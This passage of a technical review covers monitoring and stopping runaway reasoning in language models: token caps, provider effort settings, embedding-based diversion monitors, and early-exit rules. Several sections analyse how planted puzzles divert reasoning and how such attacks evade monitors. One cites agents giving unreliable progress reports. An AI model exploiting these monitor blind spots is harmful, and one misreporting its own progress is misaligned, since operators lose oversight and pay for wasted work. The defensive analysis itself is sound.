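Changing the task causes more trouble. Aziz and Kibria calibrated their length rules on short answers to reading-comprehension questions. The percentile rule then flagged 69% of ordinary programming runs, and the z-score rule flagged 80%.

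A cap scaled to difficulty is meant to avoid this. A predictor estimates how much reasoning the question needs, and the cap is some multiple of that estimate. SelfBudgeter, a related method cited by Aziz and Kibria, learns to allocate a reasoning budget before or during generation. In the log-normal example, if the predictor accounts for half the variance in log length, only 0.16% of ordinary traces exceed eight times their predicted length, compared with 1.9% that exceed a fixed cap of eight times the overall median.

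The predictor will sometimes underestimate how much reasoning a hard question needs because the question looks easy, and the cap will then cut the reasoning off too early. If the predictor reads the whole input, including a puzzle planted by an attacker, it may correctly predict a long trace and raise the cap to allow it. Predicting from the user's question alone prevents this but also ignores any long document that the model has to work through.

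### Budgets and effort settings in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic say their models reason less on simple requests and more on hard ones. Customers can also adjust how much a model reasons by setting an effort level. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max" and Anthropic's from "low" to "max", though not every model accepts every level.

The table compares effort levels with settings that specify a token count. The additional details come from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Google Cloud and pages on three open-source inference engines: vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, PaddlePaddle's *thinking budget* (for its FastDeploy engine) and llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2026).

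| Setting | What it covers | Enforced? | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Tendency to reason | No | No fixed limit exists |
| max_output_tokens (OpenAI) | Reasoning and answer | Yes | Generation stops with the status "incomplete" |
| max_tokens (Anthropic) | Reasoning and answer | Yes | Generation stops with the stop reason "max_tokens" |
| task_budget (Anthropic) | A whole agent task, including tool results | No | The model should wrap up, but may overrun |
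| budget_tokens, older Claude models (Anthropic) | Reasoning | No | The model may overrun; max_tokens still applies |
| thinking_budget, before Gemini 3 (Google Cloud) | Reasoning | Soft limit | The model should stop reasoning |
| thinking_token_budget (vLLM) | Reasoning | Yes | The engine closes the reasoning and the model answers |
| thinking_budget (PaddlePaddle) | Reasoning | Yes | The engine adds a line break and closes the reasoning |
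| Reasoning budget (llama.cpp) | Reasoning | Yes | The engine cuts the reasoning off and can insert a message |

An effort level changes how much a model usually reasons, but it doesn't rule out a runaway. In *thinkingLevel*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user lists nine calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the "low" level, on tasks the user describes as equally complex. Seven calls used between 113 and 3,188 thinking tokens each. The other two used about 62,900 each, together 93% of the total. These figures come from one customer, and the cause is unknown. Effort levels also differ between providers. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many models, warns that effort is relative rather than a fixed share of the output, and its gateway converts "max" to "xhigh" on some routes.

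A limit on total output is firm, but the customer can be charged without receiving an answer. OpenAI warns of this and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. NeonByteNomad reports such a case with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, and the forum reply suggests a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Anthropic suggests raising the limit if the request needed the reasoning, or lowering the effort if the model overthought it. Raising the limit doesn't help with a verbatim loop, because the customer is just charged for more repetition.

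A separate limit on reasoning avoids the problem by keeping room for the answer. vLLM starts counting at the marker that opens the reasoning. At the limit, it overrides the model's token scores to force the end-of-thinking token. If the model then opens another block of reasoning, vLLM closes it at once. The operator can add a short phrase before the end-of-thinking token to tell the model to answer now. This phrase may improve accuracy considerably. In an informal test with llama.cpp, pwilkin (2026) found 89% accuracy on programming problems with such a message and 79% without. The cut can still fall in the middle of a sentence, and llama.cpp users have asked for a less abrupt ending.

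Enforcement can also fail without warning. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a user describes a Qwen model that looped on dense document pages until it had no tokens left for the answer. The user had set a reasoning budget, but in a form that this version ignored. Neoteric's blog post *your vllm thinking budget was doing nothing with mtp on*, based on vLLM's release notes, reports that the budget also had no effect with speculative decoding before version 0.21.0, released in May 2026. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead for the model to check. Operators can test for both faults by setting a budget of 50 tokens and checking whether the reasoning stops there.

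Some commercial providers have moved away from reasoning budgets. Anthropic has deprecated budget_tokens on its Claude 4.6 models, and requests that set it on later models return an error. Customers can therefore influence how much these newer models reason, but the only limit they can enforce covers the reasoning and the answer together. Gemini 3 introduced a thinking level, and a request that sets both a level and a budget fails.

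For agents, Anthropic's task budget adds a countdown of remaining tokens that the model can see. Anthropic recommends starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of past token use per task, and the minimum is 20,000 tokens. The countdown may help a model that is reflecting too much, but it probably does little for a verbatim loop, in which the model is already almost certain of the next repeated token.

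### Why length is weak evidence

A long trace may be a runaway or a legitimate attempt at a hard question. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 requests (0.5%) run away and exceed every limit in the table below, and that the trace lengths of the other 9,950 follow the log-normal distribution above.

| Limit in tokens | Ordinary traces that reach it | Runaways that reach it | Chance that a trace at the limit is a runaway |
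|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 187 | 50 | 21% |
| 16,000 | 28 | 50 | 64% |
| 32,000 | 3 | 50 | 95% |

About 1.9% of ordinary traces exceed 8,000 tokens, which is almost four for every runaway. An operator who stops every trace at 8,000 tokens will therefore mostly stop ordinary traces on hard questions. Waiting until 32,000 tokens makes this mistake much less likely, but lets each runaway use 32,000 tokens.

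The 95% also depends on the tail of the distribution, which an operator rarely knows well. If the log-standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, about 104 ordinary traces would pass 32,000 tokens, and only about a third of the traces that reached the limit would be runaways. The share of runaways matters just as much. If 20% of requests ran away, roughly the rate among the banking agents described earlier, a trace at 8,000 tokens in the original example would have a 93% chance of being a runaway.

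Length is a good signal of runaway generation when normal outputs are short and runaways are very long. In Aziz and Kibria's experiments, ordinary question-answering runs of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model averaged 357 tokens, while runs diverted by a planted puzzle averaged 8,155. Both length rules caught every diverted run. They also caught 94% and 99% of the runs that the compression detector missed because their text was more varied. But when an attack only about doubled the output length, they caught 3% and 10% of runs.

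### The cap as a backstop

Operators should still keep a cap, because it limits the loss whatever the cause, including verbatim loops, excessive reflection, diversion, and faults that no detector anticipates. It also works when the trace is hidden or the monitor has crashed. At $25 per million output tokens, the price Aziz and Kibria give for Claude Opus 4.7, a 32,000-token cap limits the output cost of one request to $0.80.

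The cap can be high when it serves as a backstop. In the example above, lowering it from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens would save 1.2 million tokens on the 50 runaways but cut off about 184 more ordinary traces. Other signals can save many of those tokens with less harm. The three-chunk monitor in the train example stopped the loop after about 500 tokens, whereas a cap of 8,000 would have let it run 16 times as long.

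Anthropic points out that max_tokens applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the cost of an agent's task that takes many requests. Fifty requests of 32,000 tokens each would add up to 1.6 million tokens, or $40 at the same price. The program that runs the agent therefore has to keep a total for the task and stop sending requests when the total reaches a limit.

### Growth in meaning

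A token count rises just as fast when a model repeats itself as when it makes progress. Aziz and Kibria therefore also measure how much new meaning each chunk adds. Their signal, volume growth, is the change in the spread of the chunk embeddings when a new chunk arrives.

They measure the spread by the mean pairwise distance (MPD), the average straight-line distance between all pairs of embeddings. Their embeddings all have length 1, so the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity). Identical chunks are at distance 0, chunks with a similarity of 0.5 are at distance 1, and chunks with a similarity of 0 are at about 1.41. If W is the window of up to 20 earlier chunks, the volume growth at chunk t is

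VGₜ = MPD(W together with chunk t) − MPD(W).

The signal counts as abnormal when it is below 0.01.

A simpler form of the formula shows how the signal behaves. Let n be the number of earlier chunks in the window, M their mean pairwise distance, and d the new chunk's mean distance to them. The earlier chunks form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, with distances that add up to Mn(n − 1)/2. The new chunk adds n pairs, with distances that add up to nd. There are now n(n + 1)/2 pairs, so the new mean is

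[Mn(n − 1)/2 + nd] ÷ [n(n + 1)/2] = [(n − 1)M + 2d] ÷ (n + 1).

Subtracting M leaves

VGₜ = 2(d − M) ÷ (n + 1).

This derivation and the examples below are calculations from the published formula, not results that Aziz and Kibria report.

Suppose M is 1.0 and a new chunk has a mean distance of 1.1 to the earlier ones, making it slightly more novel than usual. With three earlier chunks, the volume growth is 2 × 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.05, well above the alarm level. With 20, it is 2 × 0.1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.0095, which counts as abnormal. The chunk is equally novel in both cases, but it adds less growth when the window is larger.

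An ordinary chunk, about as far from the earlier chunks as they are from one another, has d = M. Its volume growth is 0, so it meets the alarm condition at any trace length. To avoid the alarm, d must exceed M by at least 0.02 with three earlier chunks and by at least 0.105 with 20. If the chunks in a full window have a typical similarity of 0.5, the new chunk's similarity to them must be about 0.39 or lower. The window is full after 1,280 words, or about 1,700 tokens. From then on, healthy reasoning about a single problem will often count as abnormal, so the signal is not very informative on long traces.

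The signal also barely separates repetition from ordinary work. If a new chunk copies one of 20 earlier chunks and is at distance 1 from the other 19, with M also equal to 1, the volume growth is about −0.005, compared with 0 for an ordinary chunk. Once a loop has filled the window with identical chunks, both d and M are 0, so the volume growth is 0, the same as for an ordinary chunk.

Used alone, volume growth flagged only 5.3% of ordinary question-answering runs. This published error rate is better than this analysis suggests, but most of those runs were probably too short to trigger the rule. It ignores the first two chunks and needs three abnormal chunks in a row, so it cannot stop a trace before the end of the fifth chunk, after more than 400 tokens. Ordinary runs averaged 357 tokens, including the answer.

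Comparing d directly with M would remove the dependence on window size. Tracking M would also help detect loops, since M falls towards 0 as copies fill the window and stays higher while the reasoning is varied. Neither change would catch a planted task that diverts the reasoning into constantly new material, because that material spreads the embeddings in the same way that useful work does.

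## Progress toward the user's question

None of the signals described so far depends on the user's question. A model that works on an unrelated puzzle for 20 chunks can have the same recurrence rate and token count as one that works on the user's proof for 20 chunks.

### Comparing each chunk with the question

To detect diversion, Aziz and Kibria compare each chunk with the question, using a signal they call task-conditioned progress (TP). Their monitor embeds the user's question once, using the same encoder as for the 64-word chunks. The score for chunk t is

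TPₜ = (similarity of chunk t to the question) − (highest similarity of chunk t to any earlier chunk).

The signal counts as abnormal when it is below −0.738. Aziz and Kibria set this threshold by searching over combinations of thresholds on 140 ordinary traces of question answering, programming, mathematics and summarisation, and choosing the most sensitive combination that raised no false alarms.

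The second term covers the whole trace, while recurrence and volume growth cover only the last 20 chunks. The monitor must therefore keep every embedding, which takes only about 0.6 megabytes for a 32,000-token trace at four bytes per number.

Aziz and Kibria interpret a positive score as progress, since the chunk is closer to the question than to anything the model has already written. But healthy chunks will often score below zero too, because a passage of algebra, for example, usually resembles the algebra before it more than it resembles a one-line question.

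The table applies the formula to three invented chunks.

| Chunk | Similarity to the question | Highest similarity to an earlier chunk | TP | Abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted seating puzzle | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.85 | Yes |
| Summary of a news article | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.45 | No |
| Verbatim loop on the user's own problem | 0.45 | 1.00 | −0.55 | No |

The puzzle chunk has almost nothing to do with the train journey and returns to seating rules that the model has already discussed. The summary is nearly as far from its question, because an instruction such as "Summarise this article" doesn't mention the article's contents. But each chunk of the summary covers new material, so the second term stays moderate. The loop copies earlier text exactly, but its score stays above the alarm level because it is still about the user's problem.

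### Why loops on the user's problem escape

Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so TP can never be lower than a chunk's similarity to the question minus 1. An alarm requires TP below −0.738, so a chunk whose similarity to the question is 0.262 or more cannot raise the alarm, even if it repeats earlier text exactly. Below 0.262, the less similar a chunk is to the question, the less repetition is needed to raise the alarm. At a similarity to the question of 0.20, the chunk's similarity to some earlier chunk must exceed 0.938, and at 0.05 it must exceed 0.788.

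The signal is therefore suited to detecting diversion but can miss spontaneous runaways that stay on topic. Excessive reflection is even harder to detect than a verbatim loop, because rewording lowers the second term. A chunk that reconsiders the time zones in new words might have similarities of 0.45 and 0.80. Its TP would be −0.35, a better score than that of the legitimate summary.

Some spontaneous loops do fall below the limit. For example, a numerical loop could trigger the alarm because digits may have little in common with a question in words. But a monitor that splits text at spaces could miss a long decimal expansion, which contains no spaces. The monitor would treat it as one endless word and never complete the chunk.

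Diversion can also escape detection. A chunk with zero similarity to the question triggers the alarm only if its similarity to some earlier chunk is above 0.738, so a planted task that keeps moving to new material may never trigger it. An attacker can also choose a puzzle on the user's own subject, which raises the first term. When Aziz and Kibria tried this, their monitor missed most of the runs.

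### The score falls as a trace grows

The second term is the highest of a growing set of similarities, so it tends to rise as the trace gets longer, even when the model isn't repeating itself more. Suppose the similarities between honest chunks are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The next table gives the expected highest similarity and the resulting TP for a chunk whose similarity to the question is 0.05.

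| Earlier chunks | Expected highest similarity | TP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | −0.57 |
| 20 | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| 100 | 0.75 | −0.70 |
| 500 | 0.80 | −0.75 |

By 500 chunks, or more than 40,000 tokens, the monitor counts a typical legitimate chunk of this kind as abnormal. A chunk whose similarity to the question is at least 0.262 still counts as normal, however long the trace is. False alarms are most likely during long work that looks unlike the request, such as the algebra inside a lemma.

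The published tests give little evidence about this effect, because the main test model's ordinary question-answering runs averaged only about four chunks. An operator could limit the second term to the latest 20 chunks, as the other two signals do. The score would then stop falling once the window was full, but the monitor would no longer detect a passage that recurs after a longer gap.

### Drift in the final output

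When the provider hides the trace, a customer can still compare the final output with the question. Aziz and Kibria's Query Drift Monitor (QDM) splits the output into 80-word chunks and computes their mean similarity to the question:

QDM = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) ÷ M,

where s₁ to s_M are the similarities of the M chunks. It flags the output if the mean is below 0.318, and an empty output scores 0. Because this check needs the complete output, it can reveal a diversion but cannot save any tokens.

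An answer with chunk similarities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 has a mean of 0.40 and passes. A faultless news summary might score 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10 against "Summarise this article", for a mean of 0.10. QDM would flag it, as it flagged 89% of the ordinary summaries in the tests. The formula doesn't compare each chunk with earlier ones, so it can't take into account that the summary keeps covering new material.

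Averaging can also hide a partial diversion. If two chunks that answer the question score 0.60 each and two that discuss a planted puzzle score 0.05 each, the mean is 0.325 and the output passes. The threshold is also less well supported than the one for TP. Aziz and Kibria chose it by comparing ordinary outputs with outputs diverted by a planted puzzle, an attack they also use in their tests.

### Choosing the text to compare with

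Both measures depend on the anchor, the text that represents the user's request. For summaries, Aziz and Kibria recommend using the source document as the anchor instead of the short instruction. They also suggest that document anchors might defend against planted tasks on the user's own subject, but they tested neither idea.

Their encoder can't fit a long document into one embedding. The model card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, describes the encoder as a tool for sentences and short paragraphs. By default, the encoder cuts off text after the first 256 word pieces (fragments similar to tokens), which is roughly the first fifth of a 1,000-word article. A monitor would have to split the article into passages, embed each one, and use the chunk's highest similarity to any passage. The summary chunk in the first table might then score 0.65 instead of 0.10 on the first term, which would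 raise its TP from −0.45 to 0.10.

The same change can hide an attack, because the document may contain the planted task. A chunk about the seating puzzle might have a similarity of 0.70 to the passage containing the puzzle. Its TP would then be 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, and the alarm would not go off. Operators could use document anchors only for files that the user supplied and asked the model to summarise, not for pages that the application retrieved by itself. That would block planted text in retrieved pages from becoming an anchor, but a user's file can also contain planted text.

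A short follow-up question such as "And the return journey?" doesn't mention the train or the timetable it refers to, so the anchor should include the earlier messages that explain it. For an agent, the original task is a safer anchor than the latest tool result, which could come from an attacker.

### Does similarity measure progress or topic?

Even with a suitable anchor, embedding similarity mostly reflects subject matter. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Negating one of them raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. A monitor could therefore treat "the journey takes two and a half hours" and "the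 journey can't take two and a half hours" as the same step, although the second contradicts the first.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) compared the reasoning text with the correct answer, a more favourable reference point than the question. As Qwen2.5-32B worked through mathematics problems, the similarity between the text so far and the correct answer generally rose, but it rose in much the same way whether the model ended up right or wrong. Similarity to the question is unlikely to be more informative.

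A change in the embedding can also come from new wording alone. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), researchers gradually reworded programming tasks and embedded the explanations that models wrote with their code. More than half of the explanations whose embeddings moved by at least 0.30 in cosine distance still accompanied code that passed the original tests.

Some evidence suggests that embeddings capture more than topic. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compared eight attempts at one competition problem. The six that reached the same answer had very similar embeddings, while the two with other answers had different ones. However, the comparison covered only one problem and used complete solutions and an encoder with 4 billion parameters. A 64-word chunk gives a small encoder much less information.

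Testing whether one reasoning step logically implies another has given discouraging results so far. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compared an embedding-based detector of redundant steps with two detectors modelled on such tests. One used a small language model with a few examples in its prompt, but it rarely fired and saved only 8.2% of tokens. The other, which the researchers trained for the task, saved 39.9% but lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

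Another proposal is to track how the trace moves through the model's representation space. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) suggests that topic affects where a trace lies in that space, while logic governs its direction and speed. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) describes that analysis as largely theoretical and too focused on idealised logical structures. *UPAIR* (2026) measures progress from movement in the model's internal states, which only whoever runs the model can read.

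### The value of a reasoning step

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which concerns when to restart an agent, defines progress as a property of the agent's current state that predicts later verified completion. This property need not improve steadily or be expressible as a single number. A failed approach can count as progress if ruling it out makes success more likely.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) discusses a stopping rule under which the model should continue only while the expected improvement exceeds the cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of one by 2 percentage points. The expected gain is $0.02, but at $25 per million tokens the extra reasoning costs $0.025, so the model should stop.

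Estimating the gain is the hard part. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the steps so far. A process reward model, a separate model that scores reasoning steps, can estimate this probability during generation because the estimate doesn't require later steps.

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) also measures how a step affects length. It samples ten continuations with the step and ten without it, then compares their accuracy and length. For example, a 100-token step might raise the number of correct continuations from four to seven and reduce the expected remaining length from 900 tokens to 860. The estimated chance of success rises by 0.3, but the expected total length grows by 60 tokens, which gives a length score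 of −60. A 20-token round of a verbatim loop that changes neither the chance of success nor the remaining length has an accuracy gain of 0 and a length score of −20.

This method suits research better than live monitoring because it needs the correct answer, and generating ten continuations after every step could take far more compute than the runaway generation itself. Ten samples are also too few to measure small gains. When the chance of success is near one half, the difference between two ten-sample estimates has a standard error of about 0.22.

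A low score can also mean that the continuations were too short. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems. With a larger budget, the solve rate on one model's unsolved problems rose from 0% to 79%, while the other model's unsolved problems stayed unsolved. Early internal signals carried no detectable information about the outcome beyond the problem's difficulty. A predictor can therefore appear to track progress when it is only detecting that a question is hard.

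### Information gain

A monitor that doesn't know the correct answer can still measure how much a step changes the model's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. The information gain of a step is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

Guo ran Qwen3-8B step by step on mathematics solutions from other models and measured its average entropy at the positions of the correct answer's tokens. This entropy fell consistently in solutions that ended correctly. In incorrect solutions, it was typically flat or rising in the harder categories, and in the easier categories it sometimes fell but stayed higher than in correct solutions. A live monitor cannot use this method directly because it does not have the correct answer.

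*Think Less, Know More* (2026) describes a version that works during generation. After each step, it adds a phrase that introduces the final answer and records the probabilities the model gives to the candidate answers. It compares these with the previous probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the probabilities of two answers move from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence from the old distribution to the new one is about 0.37. The method stops the reasoning when the divergence falls below a threshold.

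A low value doesn't show why the answer has stopped changing. The model may have settled on an answer, or it may be working on a planted puzzle that doesn't affect its estimate of the train journey. Stopping makes sense in both cases, but in the second the trace may contain no useful answer. A genuine derivation can also leave the probabilities unchanged for a long time before its last few lines determine the answer.

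Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that greater certainty doesn't have to mean greater accuracy either. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40% and two wrong ones have 30% each. If a step raises one wrong answer to 90% and leaves 10% for the correct one, entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.33 even though the correct answer has become less probable. In their tests of 16 open-weight models, falling entropy did not reliably indicate that the correct answer had become more probable in models with only basic training. Further training generally strengthened the link, but the link could weaken when tasks exceeded a model's abilities. Monitors have to deal with many such tasks, since getting stuck can lead a model into runaway generation.

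*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that entropy fell along similar paths and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. Its results may differ from Guo's because it sampled the model's own answers, while Guo used the tokens of the correct answer. For a live monitor, information gain is therefore better evidence that reasoning is still changing the answer than that it is improving the answer.

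### Tracking subgoals

A list of subgoals gives a more concrete test of progress. To answer the train question, the model must read the two times, subtract them and state the result. Solving a seating puzzle completes none of these subgoals, and neither does bringing up the time zones again after the subtraction.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applies this idea to agents. Before the run starts, the monitor writes a list of requirements, each with a description, the evidence that would show it is complete, and a label of core or supporting. At each step, the monitor makes one language-model call to interpret the agent's action and the result. Fixed rules then use that interpretation to compute a trust score and decide whether to intervene. Because the list is written before the agent acts, later actions cannot change what counts as completion.

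Simpler rules can work when the environment shows visible changes. *LocalLSTC* (2026), a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts three consecutive steps without a visible change under the same subgoal as a stall. Three consecutive stalls end in failure. The rule exempts shell commands, which can make progress without changing the screen. It also counts a change of subgoal as progress before checking for a stall, so an agent that keeps inventing new subgoals could avoid detection.

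Tracking subgoals can show that an agent isn't making progress even as its step count rises. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) plotted subgoal completion over time and found that its agent initially spent entire runs on the first two subgoals. After training, the agent moved through the subgoals in order.

Progress is harder to track in reasoning traces than in agents' work because traces change nothing outside the text, and the right subgoals for a difficult proof may be unknown until someone finds the proof. A model may have to reject five approaches before one works, and a checklist of subgoals could show no progress during the first five. *ARBOR* (2026) avoids this difficulty in retrospective analysis by mapping each reasoning step to a state of the problem. An oracle, a program that determines whether a correct solution is still reachable from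 a state, then identifies the tokens generated in dead ends. Such an oracle is practical for some logic puzzles but unavailable for most user questions.

Asking the model how much progress it has made takes fewer resources, but the replies are unreliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that agents' progress reports could change when the conditions for continuing changed, even if their actual progress stayed the same. *BAGEN* (2026) found that models on runs that eventually failed still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Those predictions fell sharply only in the last 20% of the run. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trains models to insert progress estimates into their traces, but it defines progress as the position within a completed trace, which is undefined for a loop that would never end by itself.

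## Signs that the answer is already settled

Most early-exit methods interrupt the reasoning to get a trial answer, much as *Think Less, Know More* does, instead of asking the model how far it has got. They end the reasoning if this answer has stopped changing or if the model gives it a very high probability. Their designers wanted to save tokens on ordinary questions, where a model often reaches its answer and then keeps checking it.

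Early exit therefore checks for traces that are finished, meaning further reasoning would no longer change the answer, while a runaway monitor checks for traces that are stuck, meaning further reasoning brings an answer no closer. The looping train trace is finished after one sentence, and the repetition that follows makes it stuck as well. A trace that keeps trying and failing to find a proof is stuck without ever having been finished.

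### Trial answers that stop changing

In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) check for a settled answer after every sentence of reasoning. Their program adds the end-of-thinking token, lets the model write an answer, and then resumes the reasoning. It ends the reasoning once ten checks in a row have produced the same answer.

Suppose a simpler program prompts the model for a trial answer every 200 tokens and stops after three matching answers in a row. If it gets 12, 15, 15 and 15, it stops at 800 tokens. If the model would have kept checking 15 until token 2,000 without changing it, the program saves 1,200 tokens and returns the same answer. But if the model would have found a mistake at token 900 and corrected 15 to 18, the program returns the wrong answer. If the program required four matching answers instead, it would get 12, 15, 15, 15,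 18, 18, 18 and 18, and return 18 after 1,600 tokens. That rule would also fail if the wrong answer lasted for four checks.

Liu and Wang tested five open-weight models. The table shows the results for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B. Natural Questions contains factual questions, GSM8K school word problems, MATH-500 competition problems, and GPQA graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Accuracy with full reasoning (%) | Accuracy with early exit (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
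|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.0 | 38.4 | 36.7 |
| GSM8K | 89.4 | 87.6 | 18.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 14.1 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 82.0 |

The test sets for the last three rows are small (100, 100 and 30 questions), but the other four models also lost accuracy on all three. On MATH-500, the rule stopped the reasoning after fewer than 500 tokens on average. A model that has barely begun a hard problem may give the same guess for ten sentences, so agreement may show only that those sentences didn't affect the guess. On factual questions, stopping early helped because the model sometimes produced the right name and then rejected it in later reasoning.

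Stopping early also saves less on harder questions. When Liu and Wang cut complete traces from this model at each sentence, answers to factual questions had usually settled almost immediately. Answers most often settled about 80% of the way through the trace on the two sets of mathematics problems, and about 90% on GPQA and AIME.

### Confidence in one trial answer

A program can also exit after a single trial answer if the model is confident enough in it. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduce a method of this kind called DEER. It watches for the word "Wait", which often marks the start of a new line of thought, and replaces it with a prompt for the final answer. It then computes the confidence

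C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in the trial answer. If C exceeds 0.95, DEER closes the reasoning and the model writes its final answer. Otherwise DEER discards the trial answer and the reasoning continues.

If the two digits of "15" have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80, C is about 0.89 and the reasoning continues. In longer answers, the averaging can hide a low probability. If nine tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and the one decisive token has a probability of 0.70, C is about 0.96 and DEER still exits.

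Yang and colleagues tested DEER on 11 models and 10 benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. They report that it shortened the reasoning by 19% to 80% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 percentage points. They also ran Dynasor-CoT, which prompts the model for an answer at fixed token intervals and stops after three agree. On three models, it saved only 7% to 16% of tokens and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Requiring three agreeing answers was thus more cautious than requiring ten, as Liu and Wang did, probably because the checks were further apart.

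Part of DEER's gain in accuracy probably comes from weak baselines. Generation stopped at 16,384 tokens, and a run that reached this limit without an answer presumably counted as wrong. With full reasoning, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 23.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, required the baseline to answer when it reached its limit. In their comparison, DEER lowered average accuracy by 1.0 to 3.7 points on four models.

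Confidence scores also aren't comparable across models. Yang and colleagues had to lower the threshold for a Nemotron model that was rarely confident. Qwen3 models are confident too often, so DEER also requires them to produce the end-of-thinking token after the trial answer. In a test on MATH-500, *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) found that this requirement alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone.

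DEER did much worse when another group reproduced it. *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91.4% to 51.2% in its reproduction with Qwen3-8B. A missing end-of-thinking condition might explain the drop. Operators should test such a rule on their own models before trusting the published savings.

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a related rule that stops reasoning when the average entropy of the trial answer falls below a threshold.

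### Confidence over time

DEER cannot stop a trace that stays uncertain, and such traces use many tokens. Hosseini and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's correct AIME traces averaged 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. Their method, CoDE-Stop, therefore has one test for finished traces and another for stuck ones.

Like DEER, it elicits a trial answer at each "Wait". It exits if the confidence reaches a threshold that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two pauses. To find stuck traces, it counts pause i as unstable if

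2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55,

where cᵢ is the confidence at that pause. The left-hand side is the value the confidence would reach at the next pause if it kept changing at the same rate. A low value therefore means that the confidence is low and not rising quickly enough, or that it has just dropped. At pause k, each unstable pause adds 1 + ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) to a running score, where Tᵢ and Tₖ are the token positions of the two pauses. CoDE-Stop ends the reasoning when the score reaches a threshold.

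Suppose the confidence is 0.60 at token 1,000, 0.45 at token 1,500 and 0.48 at token 2,000. The formula gives 0.30 for the pause at token 1,500 and 0.51 for the one at token 2,000, so both are unstable. They add 1.29 and 1 to the score, for a total of 2.29. The threshold for Qwen3-4B on AIME is 5.3, so the reasoning continues. If every pause were unstable and the pauses were evenly spaced, the score would pass 5.3 at the fourth pause.

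The score gives older instability more weight because early confidence separates correct traces from incorrect ones better than late confidence does. The weights also make the score partly a measure of length. A single unstable pause at token 500 adds 5.16 to the score by token 32,000, almost enough to end the reasoning by itself. When Hosseini and colleagues normalised the weights to remove this effect, the savings nearly disappeared.

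The right threshold depends heavily on the model and the task. On AIME it is 5.3 for Qwen3-4B but 90.7 for DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, which pauses about seven times as often. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K it is 0.9, and since every unstable pause adds at least 1, the first one ends the reasoning. Using that threshold on mixed traffic would cut off the reasoning on many hard problems at the first unstable pause.

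Across four models and four sets of benchmarks, CoDE-Stop used 19% to 43% fewer tokens than full reasoning, counting its trial answers, and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 5.2 points. On these ordinary questions, its extra test for stuck traces saved a further 4% to 8% of tokens compared with DEER and lowered accuracy by another 0.5 to 1.5 points.

### Reflection that repeats itself

REFRAIN, the method of Sun and colleagues, reads the trace without eliciting trial answers. It splits the trace into steps at blank lines and stops when three conditions hold:

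- an earlier step contains a phrase such as "the answer is";
- the current step contains a reflective phrase, such as "wait", "let me check" or "alternatively";
- the current step's highest embedding similarity to any earlier step reaches a threshold.

It uses the same small encoder as Aziz and Kibria's monitor. Because it requires an earlier answer, it allows a model to repeat itself while still looking for one.

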